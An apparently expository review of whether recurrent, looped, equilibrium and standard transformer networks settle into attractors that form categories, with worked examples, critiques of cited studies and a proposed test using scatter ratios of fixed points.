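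The result also depends on the input one holds constant. In the map x → tanh(2x + b), for example, the input b determines whether there is one attractor or two. The fixed points of the sine-wave network did not exist without its input. One should therefore repeat the search with several inputs that the network actually receives. Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with the average word vector and got the same results, but that vector lies within 0.008 of zero, so the input barely changed.

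A search from too few starting points can miss fixed points. If 1% of starts lead to a particular fixed point, 100 independent starts will miss it 37% of the time, and 600 will miss it about 0.2% of the time. A simple check is to double the number of starts and see whether new fixed points appear. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000 starts. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used six for each rhythm, all close to the network's average activity. Six may be enough to find a fixed point near a given rhythm, but not to show how many fixed points the network has.

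Finally, a slow transient can look like an attractor. In the example with b = 0.55, the state moves by less than 0.01 per step between steps 8 and 15, and then leaves. A cutoff on q isn't enough to tell the two apart, partly because studies define q differently. Maheswaranathan and colleagues divide the squared step by the number of units and accept values below 10⁻⁸. This allows a typical change of 0.0001 per unit at each step, which could add up to about 0.02 over a review. That is small enough for their purpose, but meeting the cutoff doesn't show that the state would stay there forever.

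Running a network for much longer than in training tests whether its state converges. *Characterising representation dynamics in recurrent neural networks for object recognition* (2023) ran four networks for 80 steps after training them for 10. Their states changed less and less, and accuracy fell by at most about 6%. But Linsley and colleagues had found that their contour-tracing network's answers deteriorated when it ran for more steps than in training, so convergence has to be tested in each network. The changes also shrank over time in the object-recognition networks before training, so here too the networks had not learned the tendency to settle.

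## Networks that apply one block repeatedly

A recurrent network reuses its weights by design. We can also turn other networks into dynamical systems by repeatedly feeding their output back in, as long as the output has the same format as the input. Researchers have done this with autoencoders and with blocks of transformer layers, and the states often settle, though a settled state does not necessarily represent a category.

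### Autoencoders fed their own output

Besides the autoencoder that stored 500 photographs, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained one on 2,000 images of handwritten digits. It stored all of them as attractors, which they again confirmed from the eigenvalues. This autoencoder can return a new digit nearly unchanged after one pass, but applying it repeatedly to its own output leads to one of the training digits.

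The eigenvalue check covers only the training images, so they also searched for spurious attractors. They started the 500-photograph network from 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and applied it repeatedly until a step changed the image by less than 10⁻⁸. They found no attractors other than the training photographs. If one in 10,000 new photographs led to a spurious attractor, the chance of finding none in 40,000 independent starts would be only about 2%, so any spurious basins are probably small. Some other autoencoders in the study did have spurious attractors.

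Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that an autoencoder trained on a single example stores that example as an attractor. For larger training sets, the evidence is experimental. Attractors appeared with every combination of activation function and optimizer that made the training loss small enough.

Each of these attractors is a single training example, not a category. The loss is lowest when the network reproduces every photograph exactly, so two photographs of dogs do not merge into a prototype, as similar patterns can in a Hopfield network with Hebbian weights. One could still use the network as a classifier by labeling each basin with the class of its training image. This would be much like looking up a similar training image, since some badly corrupted photographs converged to a similar training photograph instead of their original. But because the network would settle on the training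 images themselves, the classes would remain about as scattered as they are in the raw pixels.

The training target determines what the network stores. One network was trained to turn each of 389 film frames into the next. It stored the whole film as a repeating cycle, which it reached even when started from random noise.

### Layers defined by a fixed point

A deep equilibrium model outputs a state z that solves z = f(z, x) for the input x. A numerical solver searches for this state directly instead of applying the map f a set number of times.

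Such a solver can find a repeller or a saddle, just as the search for fixed points in recurrent networks can. One therefore has to check the eigenvalues to know whether the solution is an attractor.

Sun and Shi (2024), in *Understanding Representation of Deep Equilibrium Models from Neural Collapse Perspective*, ask whether the fixed points of a class collapse to a single point. They model the equilibrium layer as linear and treat the features that enter it as free variables. With balanced classes, the solution with the lowest loss shows full neural collapse. With unbalanced classes, the fixed points of each class still coincide, but the simplex frame and the alignment disappear. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 agreed with these results.

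They also argue that with unbalanced classes, an equilibrium layer stays closer to the simplex than an ordinary layer does. The proof requires 2S_ij − m_ij to be positive, where S_ij is the dot product of the simplex vectors for classes i and j, and m_ij is the dot product of the features that enter the layer. Over all i and j, the S_ij sum to zero and the m_ij sum to the squared length of a vector, which can't be negative. The condition therefore can't hold for all i and j at once, and the experiments support the claim about unbalanced classes better than the theorem does.

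The linear assumption also limits what we can conclude from the theory about settling. A linear layer has the form z = Wz + x, so its fixed point is (I − W)⁻¹x. Because (I − W)⁻¹ is invertible, two different inputs always have different fixed points. Exact collapse can therefore happen only if the features of a class already coincide when they enter the layer.

The layer can still improve the scatter ratio. Suppose W multiplies the direction that separates two classes by 0.9 and the direction of spread within them by -0.9. At the fixed point, the layer has scaled the first direction by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and the second by 1/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.53, which makes the scatter ratio 361 times smaller.

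### Which looped language models settle

A looped language model applies one block of transformer layers several times before it predicts the next token. Many designs also have ordinary layers before the block, called the prelude, and after it, called the coda. With input injection, the prelude's output enters the block again at every loop.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four models for 128 loops on 256 maths problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its state in the last loop.

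| Model | Input injection | Loops in training | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | Yes | 32 | Settles |
| Llama, converted to a looped model | Yes | 32 | Settles |
| Parcae | Yes | 8 | Settles |
| Ouro | No | 4 | Keeps drifting |

In the models that settle, each layer of the block has its own fixed point. The state still moves from layer to layer, but it follows the same path in every loop.

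Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, measure convergence for each token by the relative change of its state h from one loop to the next:

ρ_r = ‖h_r − h_(r−1)‖ / ‖h_(r−1)‖

A token has converged at loop r if this change is below 2% at that loop and at every later loop measured. In a 100-million-parameter model with Huginn's design, 13,707 of 13,709 tokens converged within 32 loops. The median token converged at about loop 7 in a model trained with an average of 5 loops, and at about loop 11 in one trained with an average of 25. The two models also differed in other ways, so the number of training loops may not explain the whole gap.

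A change of 2% doesn't show how far away the fixed point is. If each step is half as long as the one before, the state has at most another 2% of its length to go. If each step is 0.9 times as long, it may have another 18% to go. Steps can also shrink without the state settling, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit though its terms shrink. Blayney and colleagues found that Ouro's steps also became small, but its state did not reach a fixed point.

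Huang and colleagues therefore ran a much stricter test on 304 passages of 1,535 tokens each. The states had to change by no more than 0.001% per loop for eight loops and then pass further checks, within a limit of 1,024 loops. About a third of the passages failed, and those that passed typically needed more than 100 loops. Most tokens come close to a fixed point quickly, but a whole passage takes far longer to meet the strict test because a single slow token is enough to make it fail.

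Blayney and colleagues searched the full set of test problems for tokens whose states kept cycling or drifting instead of settling over 128 loops. In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens did this, and the share rose to 0.14% when a long description of the assistant's character preceded the problem. In the converted Llama, the share rounded to zero. The exact figures depend on thresholds the researchers chose by eye.

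Overshooting can cause such cycles. Suppose the map near a fixed point at 0 is z → −1.2z, so each step lands on the other side of 0 and slightly further away. If the state moves only halfway to its new value, the map becomes z → 0.5z + 0.5(−1.2z) = −0.1z, and the state quickly settles at 0. Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues prove in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) that small enough steps make a fixed point attracting whenever every eigenvalue has a real part below 1. Their puzzle-solving model shortens its steps when progress stalls and stops once its state has nearly settled, so it can run more loops on harder puzzles.

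### Training a model to reach a fixed point

The usual training loss rewards good predictions after a certain number of loops, whether or not the state has settled. Huang and colleagues compared ways of training models with 100 million parameters. The table gives the models' perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

| Training | 5 loops | 64 loops |
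|---|---|---|
| Always 5 loops, gradient through all of them | 20.6 | 26.1 |
| Always 5 loops, gradient through the last two | 22.3 | 22.7 |
| Random number of loops, averaging 5 | 21.2 | 20.9 |

The first model predicts best at the depth it was trained for, and its predictions get worse with further loops. In the second, the gradient trains the block to predict well from whatever state it receives, which favours states that further loops leave unchanged. Training with a varying number of loops gives similar stability and loses less accuracy at five loops.

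Settling doesn't guarantee good predictions. On the strict test, a model always trained with five loops settled for 206 of the 304 passages, compared with 191 for a model trained with random depths. The five-loop model's states often reach fixed points eventually, but its predictions had already worsened by loop 64.

Ouro, which drifts, loses accuracy when it runs for more loops than it did in training. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Ouro on maths problems, varying the number of loops at random and penalising an estimate of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of maths problems.

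| Model | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ouro | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| Random loops and penalty | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

The new training raised peak accuracy and reduced the later decline, but accuracy still dropped by almost nine percentage points between four and eight loops. The same method worked better on the simpler task of adding four-digit numbers, where a small model stayed at 100% accuracy however many loops it ran. Without the penalty, some small models settled into states that gave wrong answers.

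*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) makes the fixed point part of the model's definition. An ordinary transformer proposes an output vector, and a second, usually smaller transformer refines it, with a solver searching for the fixed point. At 770 million parameters, this design reached a perplexity of 12.1 on held-out web text, compared with 12.5 for Parcae and 13.1 for a standard transformer of the same size.

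The benefit was less consistent on hard Sudoku puzzles, where the researchers replaced the repeated updates of an existing model, TRM, with a solver. With 7 million parameters, the solver version solved 54% of the puzzles and TRM solved 75%. With 27 million, the solver version solved 91% and TRM solved none.

### When extra loops stop helping

Predictions often stop improving after the first few loops. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's language models predicted best after one refinement step, and the first transformer's proposal was almost as good. The first transformer is trained together with the loop and learns to produce proposals close to the fixed point, so much of the loop's benefit in these models comes during training.

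In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) tracked individual tokens in a small model trained with an average of about eight loops. Logan counted a token as still moving if its next-token probabilities changed between loops by a KL divergence of more than 0.001.

| Loops | Tokens still moving | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 3.80 |
| 8 | 10% | 3.20 |
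| 16 | 0.1% | 3.20 |
| 32 | – | 3.20 |

The median token's representation stopped changing by about loop 6. Spaces settled earliest and content words latest. Ending the loops for each token once its predictions had settled gave the same quality as running eight loops for every token, and used an average of 4.9 loops. These results come from one training run.

The point where gains end may partly depend on how many loops a model trained with. A smaller model that Logan trained with an average of four loops stopped improving at four. Parcae levels off near its training average of eight, and Ouro peaks near the four loops it trained with. Huginn, which trained with an average of 32 loops, is a partial exception. Blayney and colleagues trained linear probes on its states to pick the right answers to science questions, and the probes' accuracy rose steeply for about 10 loops and then levelled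 off.

### One fixed point per input

In a Hopfield network, the input sets only the starting state, so many inputs can share an attractor. With input injection, the map depends on the input, so each input has its own fixed point.

The map z → 0.5z + x converges for every input x, but no two inputs end at the same state. For an input of 1.0 it settles at 2.0, and for an input of 1.1 it settles at 2.2. For any one input, all starting states lead to the same fixed point, so the basin is the whole line and does not indicate the input's category.

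If the input entered only at the start, the map would be z → 0.5z, and repeating it would erase every input by taking it to 0. Language models can have the same problem. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad tested 60-million-parameter models. When they supplied the first transformer's proposal only as the starting state, 12.4% of tokens converged and perplexity was 51.9. When they added the proposal to the state at every step, 99.7% converged and perplexity fell to 34.1. Huang and colleagues trained a five-loop model without injection, and its perplexity rose from 40 at 5 loops to more than 9,000 at 64. That model also had a frozen prelude, so the lack of injection may not explain the whole difference from their other models.

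A map without input injection can keep categories apart if it has several attractors, as z → tanh(2z) does. Injection removes the need for several attractors, because the input can then determine where the state settles.

Convergence with injection can also come from the architecture alone. In randomly initialized 12-layer models, Blayney and colleagues found that injection led to stable fixed points with most placements of the normalization steps, while none of the designs was stable without it. A model can therefore converge reliably before it has learned any categories.

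The fixed points can still form clusters. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from -1 to 1, with negative inputs in one class and positive inputs in the other. In all three maps below, each input converges to its own single fixed point.

| Map | Scatter ratio of the fixed points |
|---|---|
| z → 0.5z + x | 0.33, the same as for the inputs |
| z → tanh(−0.9z + x) | 0.32 |
| z → tanh(0.9z + x) | 0.06 |

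The last map pushes the fixed points towards the two ends of their range, leaving about 10% of them between -0.5 and 0.5. The second map has a weight of the same size but the opposite sign, and it barely changes the ratio. A convergence test would give the same result for all three maps.

With a larger weight, as in z → tanh(2z + x), inputs close to zero have two attractors, and the starting state determines which one the network reaches. Models such as Huginn start from a random state, so if their end state depends on the start, an input's category may not be fixed.

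### Testing whether the fixed points form categories

To find out whether a looped model settles into categories, we can compute the scatter ratio over its fixed points:

1. Choose labelled inputs that played no part in training, and one layer of the block at which to record the state. The layers have different fixed points, so mixing them would add spread that has nothing to do with the classes.
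2. Run the block on each input until the relative change stays far below 2%, then keep going to rule out slow drift. Report how many inputs failed to settle.
3. Repeat from several random starting states and check that each input returns to the same fixed point.
4. Compute the scatter ratio of the fixed points.
5. Compute the same ratio for the prelude's output, for the state after each loop, and for an untrained copy of the model. Repeat with shuffled labels.

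If the ratio falls from loop to loop and ends well below its value in the prelude's output, the loop is separating the classes. If the ratio is already equally low in the prelude's output, the loop only preserves categories that earlier layers formed. If the ratio stays near its value for shuffled labels, the model converges without forming these categories, although it may form others that the labels don't mark.

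Sun and Shi come close to this test in their work on equilibrium models, because they examine whether inputs of the same class have the same fixed point. The rising probe accuracy in Huginn is weaker evidence. It shows that the right answer became easier to read from the state, which can happen even if the fixed points remain spread out.

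## Deciding whether the attractor model fits a feedforward network

Because an ordinary feedforward network has no loop, anyone who calls its categories attractors is drawing an analogy with recurrent networks. Four questions show how far the analogy holds:

1. Does the network apply the same map at every step? If each layer has its own weights, "fixed point" and "basin of attraction" have no strict meaning for the stack as a whole.
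2. Does it take enough steps to settle? A map can have an attractor that the state is still far from when the network stops.
3. Would one more application leave the state unchanged? If not, the state is only passing through.
4. Do many inputs converge to few states? If every input has its own fixed point, as in many looped models, settling doesn't sort inputs into categories.

If the answer to the first question is no, the attractor model does not strictly apply. The answers to the other questions can still show which weaker claim is justified.

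### Contraction without attraction

A layer contracts if it brings states closer together. Suppose the first layer of a network computes 0.5x + 1 and the second computes 0.5x − 1.

| Start | After the first layer | After the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 |
| -10 | -4 | -3 |

The gap between the two states shrinks from 20 to 5, but neither state has settled. Another layer like the second would move them to 0 and -2.5. Another layer like the first would leave 2 in place, because 2 happens to be that layer's fixed point, but would move -3 to -0.5.

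If the network instead looped through the same two layers, each loop would compute 0.25x − 0.5, and the repetition would create an attractor at −2/3 to which every state would converge.

Contraction alone does not separate categories either, because shrinking every distance by the same factor leaves the scatter ratio unchanged.

The eigenvalues of a single layer can also mislead, because they describe what happens when that layer is applied repeatedly, while a feedforward network applies a different layer at each step. For example, the maps (a, b) → (10b, 0) and (a, b) → (0, 10a) have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice sends every state to the origin. But applying the second map and then the first turns (a, b) into (100a, 0).

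### Layers as time steps

The main argument for treating layers as time steps starts from skip connections. A residual network adds each layer's output to a running state. Euler's method, a simple way to solve a differential equation, also adds one small change after another. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, compare the two:

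Network: x_(n+1) = x_n + (1/N) f(x_n, θ_n)

Equation: dx/ds = φ(x, s), with s running from 0 to 1

Here N is the number of layers, θ_n is the weights of layer n, and φ is a smooth function that matches f at every layer. The factor 1/N makes the steps small. A standard transformer has no such factor, so each block takes a step of size 1 in the notation of *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026).

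The steps must be small, and neighbouring layers must also have similar weights. Suppose f = θ² and the weights alternate between 1 and -1. Every layer then adds 1/N, so the network moves the state from 0 to 1. In the matching equation, the weight changes gradually between 1 and -1. The state hardly moves when the weight is near 0, so it only reaches 1/3, no matter how many layers the network has.

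Training can keep the weights of neighbouring layers similar. Sander and colleagues prove this for deep linear networks whose neighbouring weights start out similar, provided the initial loss and weights are small enough. The network then approaches a differential equation as the number of layers N grows. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for nonlinear networks whose initial weights vary smoothly with depth.

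Training usually starts from independent random weights in each layer. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) explains that, with steps of size 1/√N, such weights lead to a stochastic equation, in which random noise keeps changing the state. According to work reviewed in *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026), an ordinary equation can reappear if the layers also become infinitely wide, because the average over infinitely many random weights can vary smoothly with depth. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) shows that if the weights approach no common pattern as depth grows, networks of different depths can each follow a different equation.

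In practice, feedforward networks often don't follow a differential equation closely. A differential equation can be run backwards, so if a network follows one closely, we should be able to recover its early activations from its last. Sander and colleagues tried to train a ResNet-101 on ImageNet using activations recovered this way, and failed. The method did work for fine-tuning very deep networks that had first been trained with the same weights in every layer.

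Language models probably don't use depth mainly to follow a smooth equation either. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) argues that if they did, their loss after full training would fall in inverse proportion to the cube of depth, rather than to depth itself. *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks* (2026) converts a pretrained model by turning each attention and MLP step into a small differential equation and then training further, but every layer still has its own equation.

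Even a network that follows its equation exactly may not settle into an attractor, because the rule φ can change with s and the equation runs for only one unit of time. For example, dx/ds = −x has an attractor at 0. A 10-layer network multiplies the starting state by 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and a 100-layer network multiplies it by 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The exact solution's factor is also about 0.37. Adding layers approximates the same path more accurately, but it doesn't bring the state closer to 0.

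A looser version of the analogy is iterative refinement, in which each layer slightly improves the same estimate. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites two findings that fit this idea. A linear map can predict a layer's representations almost perfectly from the previous layer's, and removing many layers causes little loss. Neither finding shows that the state settles, because skip connections already tend to keep neighbouring representations similar and the best linear map can differ from layer to layer.

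### Copying the result of settling

A feedforward network can also reproduce the state that a recurrent network settles into, without settling itself. In *Feed-forward approximations to dynamic recurrent network architectures*, Muir (2017) ran small recurrent networks until they reached fixed points, then trained two-layer ReLU networks to map each input directly to its fixed point.

One of the recurrent networks had two groups of units that competed until only the group with the stronger input stayed active. Its feedforward copy switched between the groups almost as sharply and put the border in nearly the same place, misclassifying only some inputs close to it. Another recurrent network, with 40 units, turned broad, noisy signals about a line's angle into a clean peak, and its copy also sharpened the signals and removed noise.

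Muir trained the second copy with a constant background of 0.5 added to every input. It worked well for backgrounds up to about 2 but failed above that, while the recurrent network handled all the backgrounds tested. The copies also do not use previous activity, so they cannot reproduce a network whose starting state determines which attractor it reaches.

A feedforward network can compute the result of a settling process without settling itself. For example, repeatedly applying the map z → 0.5z + x with x held fixed settles at z = 2x. A feedforward network can compute 2x in one pass, but feeding each output back as the next input turns 1 into 2, then 4, then 8. Sharp boundaries and resistance to noise therefore do not show that a network settles.

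### Paths through the residual stream

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) looked for attractor-like behaviour in a trained language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the residual stream at the last token, before and after attention in each of the model's 32 layers. They then moved the stream to points on a grid along its two directions of greatest variance and let the remaining layers run.

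After shifts at layers 7, 15 and 23, the stream tended to move back towards its normal path. After shifts at layer 0 it often ended far from that path, and shifts at layer 31 had even larger effects. The middle layers therefore seem able to correct some large disturbances. The evidence is limited, though, because the test used one short prompt and two of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. The test also didn't include an untrained copy of the model, so it's unclear how much of the recovery was due to training.

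The rest of their data suggests that the stream does not settle. When a state settles at a fixed point, its steps eventually get smaller, but the stream's activations and steps both grew from layer to layer, most steeply in the last third of the network. The stream's direction did change less in later layers, so one could argue that the direction settles while the length grows. This weaker claim is reasonable, since the model normalizes the length before making a prediction, but it would still need to pass the four questions.

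Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobian of every layer in three language models. Every layer had some eigenvalues above 1 in absolute value, including 17% to 30% of them in Llama's middle layers. But when they multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers together, most of the effect of a small disturbance ended up in a few directions. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry most of the effect, was about 436 for Llama's last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole network. In OLMo, the effective rank of the whole network fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after, so the narrowing is largely learned.

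This narrowing could help a network ignore irrelevant differences between inputs, but it does not even show that disturbances shrink. Suppose a network stretches one direction by 100 and three others by 10. Its effective rank is about 1.2 because the first direction dominates, but every disturbance grows at least tenfold.

### Basins defined by their output

Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) use "basin" differently in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, to mean a set of states that the remaining layers map to the same output, or to nearly the same output probabilities. They state that these are not strictly basins of attraction, because the update rule changes from layer to layer.

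Every classifier has basins of this kind, because they are its decision regions at an inner layer. Finding them is therefore not evidence that activations settle. Measuring how early in the network the output becomes fixed is more informative.

The researchers studied this in Pythia-410M, a language model with 24 layers. From a chosen layer onwards, they removed attention's contribution at every position except the last. They then examined the model's predictions after two earlier words in the prompt "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods". The table shows the change in entropy, a measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are.

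| Attention removed from layer | Change after "recognition" | Change after "symbolic" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.77 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 2.21 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 2.39 |
| 15 | 0.34 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 23 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Nishikawa and colleagues interpret this as two stages, in which attention first selects a region and the MLPs then refine the state within it. But starting later also means removing attention from fewer layers (only one when starting at layer 23), so the effect would tend to shrink even if no region had been selected. Removing attention from the same number of layers at different depths would be a fairer test.

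Whether a prediction appears unchanged also depends on the measure. When the researchers removed attention from layer 0 onwards, the gap between the two highest scores after "symbolic" changed by only 0.008, while the entropy changed by 3.84. A small change in one measure therefore doesn't show that the prediction stayed the same. The researchers set no threshold for an unchanged output, so they report no depth at which a prediction becomes fixed.

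In a second experiment, they removed either attention or the MLPs at every position and tracked the rank of the model's original top prediction. These are the results for the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when":

| Removed from layer | Rank without attention | Rank without MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 |
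| 20 | 1 | 2 |

By this measure, the MLPs mattered most in the early layers, which is not what the two-stage account suggests. The entropy results fit that account better. With removal from layer 12, entropy changed by 5.03 without the MLPs but by only 0.56 without attention. Attention and MLPs therefore affect the output differently, but the evidence for two stages is mixed.

### What the questions say about stable regions

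The four questions also apply to the activation plateaus in language models. The answer to the first is no, so the second and third have no strict answers. Plateaus become flatter over several layers, but Llama's residual stream takes its largest steps near the end, which does not suggest that it is settling.

The answer to the fourth question is only partly yes. Many slightly altered versions of one activation lead to nearly the same output, but a category region has to contain many different inputs. To test for one, we would need to run labelled inputs through the model and check whether inputs in the same class share a region.

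"Stable region" is therefore an accurate term for these findings, but "basin of attraction" is not.

### Clusters of tokens in self-attention

Mathematicians can prove much more about transformers if all layers share the same weights, because the layers then do apply one map repeatedly. Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, studies the update

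x_i ← normalize(x_i + η V Σ_j A_ij x_j)

Here x_i is the vector of token i, A_ij is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j, V is a matrix of weights, and η is the step size. "Normalize" means scaling the result back to length 1. The model leaves out the MLPs, and every token can attend to every other.

When V is symmetric and its largest eigenvalue is positive and unique, the main attractor is consensus, in which all tokens have the same vector, pointing along the eigenvector for that eigenvalue. A simple case shows why tokens come together. Suppose two tokens lie 60° on either side of a line and each attends equally to itself and the other, with η = 1 and V the identity matrix. Each update halves the tangent of their angle to the line, so the angle falls to 41°, then 23°, then 12°.

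Some starting states can lead to two opposite groups of tokens instead. Altafini also tested the weights of ALBERT, a language model whose layers share weights. Repeating ALBERT's attention step without its MLPs led to consensus, though the complete model may behave differently.

Tokens can also form several clusters that last a long time. Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, study a simpler model in which similar tokens attend to each other most. In the limit of infinitely many tokens and dimensions, well-separated clusters are fixed points. With finitely many tokens, a little attention leaks between clusters, so they slowly drift and can merge. For small clusters, the time before they merge scales as

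exp(β√N Δ)/(γN)

where N is the number of both tokens and dimensions, β is the sharpness of attention, Δ is the gap between similarity within and between clusters, and γ is the step size. With β = 0.5, Δ = 1 and γ = 0.3, this gives about 39 steps for N = 256 but about 29,000 for N = 1,024, up to a constant factor. A network with a few dozen layers could therefore stop long before its clusters merged. This is a clear case where the second question matters, because the state at the last layer can look settled and still be far from the final attractor.

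Shared weights do not guarantee that a network's state will settle. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (Mireles James, 2026) reviews a proof that in a continuous-time version of self-attention, every state converges to a fixed point if the weight matrices satisfy certain symmetry conditions. Ordinary training doesn't impose these conditions. Without them, three tokens in a plane can coincide and still rotate together forever. Simulations also showed strong signs of chaos, in which tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially.

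A network can cluster the tokens within each input without grouping the inputs into categories. Suppose an image model splits each photograph into patches and treats each patch as a token. All patches of one dog photograph might converge to a single vector, and all patches of another to a very different one. The dog photographs would then not form a cluster, even though the tokens within each photograph did.

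In Altafini's model, almost all the tokens of every input can end up along the same direction, which depends on the weights and not on the input. Inputs about dogs would then be indistinguishable from inputs about cats. To test for categories, we need one vector per input, such as the average over its tokens, and a measure of how these vectors cluster across many inputs.

### The loop through generated text

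A standard language model runs in a loop when it generates text. It predicts a token, adds it to the text, and processes the longer text with the same weights. If we treat the text as the state, the model applies the same rule to it at every step.

This loop can have real attractors. Suppose a model always picks the most probable token and sees only a fixed number of recent tokens. The number of possible windows of text is finite, and each one always leads to the same next window. If the model never stops, it must eventually repeat itself, though this could take an enormous number of steps. Most systems choose tokens partly at random, so an attractor in them would have to be a set of texts that the process tends to enter and rarely leaves.

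*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) argues that hallucinations (false or invented statements) form such an attractor. Akarlar generated 20 completions for each of 61 prompts with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinations. For example, the model completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes correctly with Naypyidaw and sometimes with Yangon.

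The correct and hallucinated runs usually diverged right after the first generated token. Akarlar sees this as an early commitment to one of two basins. But two runs of any language model have identical inputs until their generated tokens differ, so they can't diverge before then. They can also stay apart without a basin, because the word "Yangon" remains in the input at every later step.

The main experiment used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another. Akarlar patched one layer at a time, just after the first generated token, with 24 trials per layer on eight prompts.

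| Patch | Best layer | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated activation makes a correct run hallucinate | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| Correct activation makes a hallucinated run correct | 33.3% | 16.0% |

For comparison, new completions without a patch were correct 10.4% of the time. Patches from correct runs of other prompts corrected 12.5% of hallucinated runs. Akarlar concludes that the hallucination basin is easy to enter and hard to leave.

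This conclusion needs a matching control for the first row, which the study lacks. If a coin lands heads 10% of the time, tossing it again will change heads to tails 90% of the time, but tails to heads only 10% of the time. This large asymmetry doesn't require an attractor. Similarly, a patch that merely disrupts a correct run could often lead to a hallucination if hallucination is the more common outcome. Patching correct runs with activations from unrelated prompts would show how much corruption comes from disruption alone.

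The 10.4% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 48 completions. In the first round of sampling, the model answered the 27 prompts correctly 32% of the time on average, and even the eight prompts with the fewest correct answers averaged 16%. If the true baseline for the patched prompts was close to 32%, even the best patch did no better than generating a new completion.

The results also varied a lot between repetitions. Akarlar tested a single patch at layer 20 in three sweeps. The patch corrupted 87.5% of correct runs in the first sweep, at most 67% in the second and 58.3% in the third. The correction rates were 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5%. Akarlar argues that escaping the basin takes sustained intervention, because correction rose from 12.5% with one patched step to 33.3% with four. But that increase is only slightly larger than the variation between sweeps.

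A probe on the prompt's activations, taken before the model generated any text, predicted how often each prompt led to hallucinations, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was not statistically significant within the larger types of prompt, such as those about invented people and places. The probe therefore mostly recognized the type of prompt. This is evidence that the model separates these types, but not that it has attractors.

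The attractor account could still be right, but testing it requires a different experiment. One could take many hallucinated texts, replace the false statement in each with something neutral, and let the model continue. If hallucination is an attractor, the model should return to the original false claim more often than it makes that claim when continuing comparable texts that never contained it. Texts that begin with different errors should also lead to similar claims.

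### What one can claim for each architecture

| Architecture | Same map at every step? | What one can claim | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopfield network with symmetric weights, updating one unit at a time | Yes | Attractors and basins | Whether each attractor is a stored pattern, a prototype or spurious |
| Recurrent network with constant input | Yes | Attractors, if nearby states converge to them | Whether the network reaches them during its task |
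| Recurrent network with changing input | No | Attractors of the map for each constant input | Whether the input stays constant long enough for the state to settle |
| Autoencoder fed its own output | Yes | Attractors of the loop | Whether they represent categories or single training examples |
| Looped or equilibrium model with input injection | Yes, for each input | A fixed point for each input, if the state settles or a solver finds one | Whether the fixed point attracts nearby states, and whether inputs of one class have similar fixed points |
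| Simplified self-attention with shared weights | Yes | Clusters of tokens, and sometimes cycles or chaos | Whether inputs of one kind also cluster |
| Feedforward or residual classifier | No | Clusters, decision regions, category regions and contraction | Whether classes separate on new inputs |
| Standard transformer, one pass | No | Stable regions and recovery from some disturbances | Whether a region holds many inputs of one kind |
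| Standard language model generating text | Yes, if the text is the state | Possible attractors among texts | Whether altered texts return more often than chance |
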